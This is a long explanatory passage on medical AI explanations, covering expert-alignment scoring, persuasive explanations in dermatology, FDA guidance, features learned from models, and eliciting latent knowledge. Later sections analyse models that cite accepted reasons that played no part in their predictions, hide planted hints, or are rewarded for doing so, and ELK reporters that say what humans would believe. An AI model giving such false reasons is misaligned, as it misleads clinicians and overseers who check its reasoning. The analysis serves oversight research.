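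Without the last two claims, the score would be 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. An explanation that mentioned only the temperature and heart rate would score a perfect 1, even if the record also showed dangerously low blood pressure. The score measures how much of the explanation experts would accept, so a model can leave out most of what they would want to know without losing points.

### Results for six models

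In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 100 cases per task. They used four prompts. The plain one asked for an answer and three to five sentences of explanation. The other three told the model to think step by step, question itself, or break the problem into smaller questions. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores among the 24 combinations of model and prompt.

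| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology: properties of a simulated universe, from a map of its matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Cosmology: type of astronomical object, from its changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Psychology: politeness of a message | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Psychology: emotion in an online comment | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Medicine: safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
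| Medicine: risk of cardiac arrest, from an ECG | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Medicine: risk of sepsis, from a hospital record | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Elaborate prompts did not raise scores on sepsis. The six models averaged 0.44 with the plain prompt and between 0.40 and 0.43 with the other three. On the emotion task, telling the models to question themselves lowered the average from 0.89 to 0.75. No model scored highest on every task. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest sepsis score (0.56) but only 0.34 for cardiac arrest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.38 for sepsis and 0.68 for cardiac arrest.

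The criteria may partly explain the low sepsis scores. All nine describe reasons to suspect sepsis, but half of the patients were labelled low-risk. When a model correctly classifies a patient as low-risk, its explanation will naturally include findings such as a normal lactate or a normal blood pressure. In an astronomy example, the evaluator gave no credit to the claim that an object's brightness had no clear period, because the criterion was about objects that do have one. If it treated normal test results the same way, many good explanations would have scored close to 0. Separate averages for high-risk and low-risk patients would show how much this affected the scores.

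The evaluator also makes mistakes. Six of the researchers, all doctoral students in machine learning, checked its marks on 35 explanations and rated them 92% accurate, counting borderline cases as half right. But the checkers often disagreed with each other, most of all on sepsis, where their agreement was 0.35 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Scores can also depend on which model assigns them. GPT-5-mini, the evaluator for the main results, gave GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations of gallbladder surgery 0.54, the lowest score among the six models. Two other evaluators gave the same explanations 0.68 and 0.69, ranking them second and first, respectively.

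### Good reasons for wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between expert alignment and accuracy. When classifying astronomical objects with the plain prompt, for example, GPT-5-mini named the right type only 19% of the time, but its explanations averaged 0.89 for expert alignment. The explanations of its wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.86, even if every explanation of a correct answer scored 1. The model cited the kinds of evidence that astronomers use, such as how quickly an object brightens and fades, but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

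It is less certain that alignment and accuracy are unrelated in general. The paper's main text describes correlations across six models' average results. With only six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. An appendix instead describes comparing 100 individual cases per task, which would give an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

The published averages for sepsis cover only six models, too few to establish much about how alignment relates to accuracy. With the plain prompt, the correlation between the two is −0.92, so models with more aligned explanations tended to be less accurate. But all six accuracies lie between 59% and 65%, and differences that small could easily be chance. With the self-questioning prompt, the correlation is +0.66, largely because of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had by far the lowest accuracy, at 32%.

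T-FIX also does not measure how much accuracy models lose by following expert rules, because it did not require them to follow any. The models were not given the criteria and could base their predictions on anything in the record. To measure the loss, researchers would have to compare such unrestricted predictions with predictions from the nine criteria alone. They would also need a different target, because the sepsis label is partly built from the same criteria.

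*CGBench*, a genetics benchmark, does give models the rules that expert panels write for judging whether a published study is evidence that a genetic variant causes a disease. Under one rule, for example, well-established laboratory studies that show no damage to the protein are strong evidence that a variant is harmless. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested eight language models on these judgments. Even when the models classified the evidence correctly, their explanations often misread the study's results or made them up. Access to the right criteria therefore did not ensure that the models applied them properly. But the correct answers were the experts' own classifications, so the benchmark cannot show how much accuracy models would lose by following the rules when predicting actual outcomes.

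### Why alignment does not prove faithfulness

A T-FIX score depends on the record, the prediction, the text of the explanation and the criteria, but not on how the model reached its prediction. Two models that give the same prediction and explanation for the same patient get the same score, even if one relied on the hour of the blood test. The sepsis prompt also tells the model to write its prediction before its explanation, so the written explanation cannot have produced the prediction, although the model may have done hidden reasoning beforehand.

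In the exam-question experiments by Afolabi, Bolla and their colleagues, models often followed planted hints without mentioning them, and often kept an answer even after a concept they had cited was removed. An evaluator like T-FIX's would not detect either problem if the explanation cited accepted medical facts.

The scoring can even penalise honesty. Suppose the model in the worked example did use the hour of the blood test, and its explanation includes an extra sentence saying so. The claim is true, the record supports it, and it helps explain the prediction. But because it matches none of the nine criteria, it scores 0 and lowers the explanation's score from 0.50 to 0.42.

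Havaldar and colleagues suggest training models to write explanations that align better with expert criteria. A developer could have a model write several explanations for each case, score them, and adjust the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The quickest way for the model to raise its score would be to stop mentioning the hour of the blood test. It could still use the hour to make predictions, because the reward depends only on the text. After training, it might make the same predictions as before and add accepted reasons afterwards.

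This is a prediction, since the researchers did not train any models on the score. The result could be better if the model had to write its reasoning before its answer, because learning to write about lactate and blood pressure might lead it to use them. But the model could also learn to write acceptable reasoning that has little influence on its answer. To tell these outcomes apart, someone would have to edit the record or the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

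Simple classifiers can be given a stricter test that does not rely on explanations in words. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, start from critical symptoms, which are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. They then look for the smallest sets of a patient's features that guarantee the model's prediction whatever the other features are. The model passes only if every such set contains the critical symptom.

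Suppose a model predicts sepsis whenever at least two of three signs are present: high lactate, fever and a fast heart rate. A patient has all three, and doctors regard high lactate as critical. Fever and a fast heart rate are enough to guarantee the prediction, so the model fails the test, even though an explanation citing the lactate would look reasonable. The test is demanding because a model can fail it just because there are two good reasons for the same conclusion. It also requires an exact calculation over a fixed list of yes-or-no features, which a language model reading a long record does not provide.

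### How explanations affect the people who read them

A convincing explanation can do harm if it makes readers less likely to notice a mistake. The largest recent test is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged each photograph with and without help from an AI model that classified ten of the 12 correctly.

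All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas it had relied on, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table shows how many percentage points the help added to their accuracy.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
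| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would beat the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Readers therefore can't tell from the average improvement that people had become worse at catching the AI's errors.

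Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had read a written explanation. They found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and participants' preference for written ones was most noticeable when the quality was low.

In this study, a separate image network made the prediction and GPT-4V then explained it. Doctors look for four signs of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser. In one case the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the error using these signs, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader who knew the checklist would recognise every reason as legitimate. Xu and colleagues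 found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in each photograph from hundreds of possibilities. The AI's help raised the share of correct first choices from 11.5% to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, its advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But the physicians got so few cases right without help that their accuracy had little room to fall. Better evidence for that conclusion is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

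Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, though the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who read the explanations were better at judging how likely their own answers were to be right, even when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got cases right only when the AI did. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. The label is imprecise, because a physician who would have missed the difficult cases anyway also counts as deferential. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

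Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave dermatologists an AI system that explained its diagnoses in their own terms, naming the signs it had found and marking where they were. The dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. Greater trust is useful only if the system deserves it. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in accuracy, but a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports an improvement.

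### What US guidance asks clinicians to be able to review

How US law treats software that supports medical decisions depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons for its recommendations. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

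One condition for the exemption is that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Software that does not meet this condition can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

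According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. Another firm, Katten, adds that the clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient and anything else, known or unknown, that bears on the recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. Urgency could be a problem for a sepsis alert, since a doctor may have little time to review anything.

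In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, who worried that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would accept an AI's decision without checking it. Three were also concerned that the AI's recommendations might depart from professional guidelines or fail to keep up with new ones.

A clinician can review a points score by redoing the sum, but she cannot tell from a language model's explanation whether the prediction depended on the reasons given. The items the law firms list would help her judge whether the software is generally reliable, but not whether a prediction depended on those reasons. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

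## Teaching experts the features a model has found

Lists of accepted criteria can grow, as SOFA's did in 2025. A model trained on outcomes could supply new entries. Experts who learn to recognise a signal the model found can adopt it as a criterion, and a model limited to accepted features can then use it too.

Researchers first look for a candidate feature inside the model. They describe it or collect examples, test whether people can learn to recognise it, and then test whether it still predicts the outcome when people score it. A feature that passes the final test is useful even if the model never relied on it, so this approach partly avoids unfaithful explanations.

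### Tumour cells near fat

The best-documented medical example began when Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues developed a neural network to predict deaths from stage II or III colorectal cancer, using slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, 2021). For deaths within five years, its AUROC was 0.70 and 0.69 in two other groups of patients from the same archive.

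A formula using nine facts that doctors already record, such as age and spread to the lymph nodes, scored about 0.68 in both groups. Adding the network's score raised this to 0.73 in one group and 0.72 in the other. The increase is an estimate of how much information about an actual outcome is missing from those nine facts. It may overstate how much is missing from pathologists' accepted signs, because the records lacked several of those signs, including tumour budding (small groups of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge).

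To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups of similar-looking patches. The mix of groups on a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores, compared with 18% for the nine recorded facts. Patches in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, far above the next-highest group's 0.97. They showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature. Used alone, a software measurement of how much of this feature each patient had gave AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the whole network's.

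Five people then judged 200 patches, half of which contained the feature. The two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the three non-pathologists got between 90.0% and 95.5%. But judging a ready-made patch is easier than searching a whole slide.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports the final test, carried out in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on local cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They agreed on the exact grade (absent, one spot, several spots or widespread) for 72% of patients, and on whether the feature was widespread for 90%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on whether it was widespread was a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.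 Studies of invasion into lymph and blood vessels, an established sign, report kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 with the standard stain.

The table gives hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The ratios compare death rates with those of the 138 patients who had none of the feature, adjusting for cancer stage.

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
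|---|---|---|---|
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Patients with the widespread feature died at nearly twice the rate of patients without it. L'Imperio and colleagues call the association quantity-dependent, but smaller amounts did not raise the death rate, so the useful distinction seems to be whether the feature is widespread. The estimates for death from the cancer are imprecise because the records attributed only 36 deaths to it. The pathologists also settled their disagreements before the analysis, so one working alone might predict less well. The study did not compare the pathologists with the network on the same slides, so it doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy they had acquired.

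### Pathologists had found a similar sign

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this work the first demonstration, to the team's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. However, the feature was not entirely new, because pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently defined a sign called SARIFA, in which tumour cells at the advancing edge touch fat cells with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

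Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, examined 175 published patches showing the network's feature. SARIFA was present in 67% of them, including all of the 25 most typical, and in none of 125 patches without the feature. In many of the patches that had the feature but not SARIFA, a little tissue separated the tumour from the fat.

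That small difference may matter, because among 138 cancers without direct contact, about a third had the network's feature, and those patients did not fare significantly worse than the rest. With only about 45 such patients, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. But if the result holds, direct contact is the dangerous part, and the image grouping had combined it with harmless patterns that look similar. Pathologists could draw this distinction because they had a visible feature whose definition they could debate, which a risk score alone would not have given them.

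There is now much more evidence for the stricter sign. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) pooled seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer. Pathologists also agreed well when identifying the sign, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.92. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients, reports that direct contact is more common in tumours that neural networks rate as high-risk. However, every study in the pooled analysis used past cases, and its authors include pathologists who developed the sign. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues call for studies that follow new patients, but even those would not show that patients do better when doctors use the sign to choose treatment.

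### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

A chess program's advantage may lie in plans that unfold over many moves, unlike the fat sign, which is visible in a single image. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such plans from the program and teach them to some of the world's best players.

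The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it chose with weaker ones it had rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line. They represented the pattern as a list of numbers, *v*, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the layer's activity at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity in a weaker line, the search is:

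minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step

The product *v* · *z* multiplies each unit's activity by its number in *v* and adds up the results. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v* pushes most of them to zero, so the pattern involves few units. The search also needs a condition, such as a minimum margin, to rule out setting every number to zero. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

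Many of the patterns were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each pattern. They used a version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the pattern, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the patterns.

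The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns common in grandmasters' games, and again from the same number of patterns common in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. Passing the novelty filter is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, since a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games.

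Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
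| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that square. In standard chess theory this would usually count as a waste of time, but the pawn move weakened the king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

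### What a study of four can show

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice that, but a simpler test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

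Even a real improvement could have causes other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The player who started with no correct answers could only improve or stay level. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have led the players to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

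No control group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison with the student network, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. But those examples also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

A study of non-experts shows why a control group matters when testing whether explanations teach people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the study, in which Warren and colleagues taught participants about blood alcohol levels. People who received explanations of what would have changed the result got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 61.4% for those who received causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Most of the first group's success therefore did not depend on the explanations. The grandmaster study,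 presented as a proof of concept, makes it plausible that experts can learn from AlphaZero's plans, but it cannot separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice.

### Markers from models of biology and medical records

People do not have to recognise a new feature by eye if a laboratory can measure it. The interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente that analyses DNA fragments in blood. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease, and researchers expected it to rely on methylation, chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

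Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The team then built a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone, starting with 2,478 candidate measurements and keeping the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data.

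The data came from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. On a separate group of 25, the simple model had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a model based on methylation. With so few people, the confidence intervals were very wide (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. A version that combined fragment length with the older markers scored 0.84 on the 25 people but only 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, so it was probably not detecting brain disease in general. Goodfire cautions that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says validation in larger groups is under way.

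A broader project, *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), has so far mostly rediscovered what doctors know. It uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from models of clinical data and matches them to coded medical concepts. The features reproduced known links with the course of liver, kidney, heart and cancer conditions, and most of the links also appeared in separate groups of patients at three sites. This is good evidence that the method can find real signals, but a new sign would still need a test like the one the pathologists in Monza carried out.

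For prostate cancer, *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) proposes a strict standard for the first step: adding or removing a feature should measurably change the predicted risk. A feature that meets this standard helps explain the model but could still be a shortcut.

### Features that are hard to teach

Some features have no short description. Schut and colleagues could describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They point out that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, so they taught grandmasters with examples instead. But a grandmaster who has learned a concept this way may be unable to write it down as a criterion for someone else to check.

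The problem may be worse in the parts of a model that contribute most to its performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent something unfamiliar, or the same concepts in a form the test missed.

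Other features are hard even to see. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina better than chance. Neural networks can, with an AUROC of up to 0.97, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that heatmaps have not revealed how they do it. As with race in X-rays, no one has identified a sign that could be taught to experts.

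Measurement can recover part of such a signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula based on properties of the retina such as its colour, the paths of its blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The formula had an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. The networks scored higher, but in other populations, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the named properties miss. The colorectal study made its comparison in the same patients, and all 200 groups of image patches together still left at least a fifth of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

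Teaching also takes time. Hospital residents may have improved after one conference on seven heart-risk factors, but they already knew how to recognise these. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to study three or four concepts, and Schut and colleagues think they might have learned more with more time or a chance to play out alternatives against AlphaZero. Wulczyn's team published the fat feature in 2021, and five years later researchers were still calling for studies of its stricter version in new patients.

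A model can change considerably in that time. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente plans to extend its model from DNA to proteins, gene activity and clinical records. If fragment length proves to be a real marker of Alzheimer's, doctors can keep using it whatever happens to the model. But a new version of the model may base its predictions on something else, and the researchers would have to search again to find out what.

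## Overseeing systems that know more than the experts

Teaching experts what a model has found can take years, and in the meantime they may have to check the work of systems that diagnose better than they do. For example, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of an October 2026 study in *Science*, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

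The test in *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, is a simulated consultation. The doctor or AI system gets a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests step by step. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full text of the case, and makes up a realistic result if the case doesn't contain the one requested. Another program then scores the final diagnosis against the correct one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as right.

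MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a set of US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison favors the system in some ways. The physicians were internists and general practitioners, but a hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. 박 credits this objection to the news site TechCrunch. The physicians also could not see or examine patients, so they lacked the bedside cues that may help doctors compete with formulas. And the simulation did not show whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working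 with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

Another 2026 study in *Science* did include real emergency cases. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases. The model consistently outperformed the physicians, but *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) recommends using such models to supplement doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients.

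### What a system can know that its reviewers do not

A system can outperform doctors while using only reasons doctors accept. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on MAI-DxO, describes a patient who had been falling for months, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and had lost teeth. GPT-5, an ordinary language model, concentrated on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who must look for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. It connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

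Any physician could check that reasoning in a minute. The system's advantage came from combining accepted signs, as did the advantage of Meehl's formulas over clinicians, so a rule requiring accepted reasons would not have reduced its accuracy in this case. The rule is harder to satisfy when a system relies on a signal that experts do not use, as the ECG network did. The rule can also fail when every step is acceptable but there are too many for a reviewer to follow.

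A model can also give good answers without reasoning well in the form doctors expect. Doctors usually list the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms and then narrow the list down. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing this list. A reviewer who judged those models by their lists would have underestimated the accuracy of their final diagnoses.

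### Three possible responses when accepted reasons fall short

In the earlier invented example, doctors accept sign A as a reason to suspect an illness but do not use sign B. Out of 1,000 patients, 250 have only B, and 150 of those 250 are ill. Suppose a model has learned what B means, but a rule requires it to justify every prediction by accepted signs. It has three options for these patients:

- It can follow the accepted signs and predict that all 250 are healthy. The explanation is faithful, but the model is wrong about 150 patients.
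- It can predict that all 250 are ill and cite some accepted sign that played no part in the prediction, such as a slightly fast pulse. The model is now wrong about only 100 patients, but its reviewers are checking a reason that isn't its own.
- It can predict that all 250 are ill and flag that accepted signs do not support the prediction.

The argument depends on the whole record and the accepted signs supporting different answers for some patients. Otherwise, the rule is harmless. When the answers differ, a model that faithfully follows the rule must sometimes give the worse one, however the rule is worded, because the accepted signs lack some of the information in the whole record.

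The third response breaks a strict version of the rule but would satisfy a looser one, which requires the model either to justify its answer in accepted terms or to state that it can't. A reviewer can't check B, but she learns which patients need another kind of check. If doctors could give the 250 flagged patients a perfect confirmatory test, total errors among the 1,000 would fall from 225 to 125. The test would be far less useful if the model cited a fast pulse for these patients, because doctors couldn't tell them apart from the others.

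### Training a model to flag the gap

Ordinary rewards would favour the second response. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct prediction and a bonus of 0.1 if it cites only accepted signs. For a patient with only B, the average rewards are:

| Response | Prediction | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the accepted signs | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predict illness, cite a false reason | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
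| Predict illness, flag the gap | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

To change the ranking, the developer has to penalize false reasons. Suppose the developer audits a random 10% of the explanations that cite accepted signs, editing the record to check whether the prediction depends on those signs. Each explanation that fails loses 3 points. If the audit detects half of the false reasons it examines, citing one lowers the score by an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 points. The total for the second response drops to 0.55, so flagging the gap now scores highest.

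The bonus keeps the model from flagging every case. For a patient with only A, predicting illness earns 0.7, and a faithful explanation adds 0.1. But the audit may sometimes fail faithful explanations too. If it failed 40% of them, they would lose 0.12 points on average, more than the bonus, and the model would do better by flagging everyone. With audits of a share *s* of explanations, a penalty *P* and a bonus *b*, the scheme works only if:

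share of false reasons that fail the audit > *b* / (*sP*) > share of faithful reasons that fail it

The middle term is one-third here. The developer can change it by adjusting the penalty, but no penalty will work unless the audit rejects false reasons more often than faithful ones. Existing tests may not distinguish the two well. For example, the deletion test that Bolla and colleagues used can reject a faithful explanation when another sign supports the same conclusion.

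### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem extends beyond medicine, and it would be more serious with systems that surpassed people in most fields. Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early results on reasoning models in 2023 convinced him, as a senior researcher at OpenAI, that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the general problem of how to get a model to report what it has learned when nobody can check the report.

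The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because that helps it forecast later images, but a person watching the screen sees a diamond.

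The obvious approach is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal activity. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One would translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into plain English, and the other would predict and report what a person looking at the screen would believe. Their answers differ only when the screen is misleading, and the training data lacks those cases because people cannot label them correctly.

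The knee study contains a real example of the second kind of reporter. A network trained on radiologists' grades of how bad each knee was reproduced those grades closely, although the same X-rays contained information about pain that the grades missed.

ARC considered several ways to favour the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. One proposal was to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating would be simpler than imitating a person. But if the predictor represents the world in terms very unlike ours, translating could be more complicated. Another proposal was to let people use AI assistance to label harder cases. This would catch more of the reporters that imitate unaided people, but a reporter could still imitate a person with assistance, and its answers would differ from the translator's on cases too hard even for that person.

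These are worst-case arguments, and real models may be easier to interpret. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe.

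That is encouraging, because the probes worked on questions harder than those they were trained on. But the researchers knew all the right answers and had planted the errors themselves. The models also had to represent ordinary facts, which people already have words for. A probe for "the patient is ill" learns from labelled examples of illness, and no such labels exist for a sign nobody has named.

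### When a less accurate model leaves fewer errors

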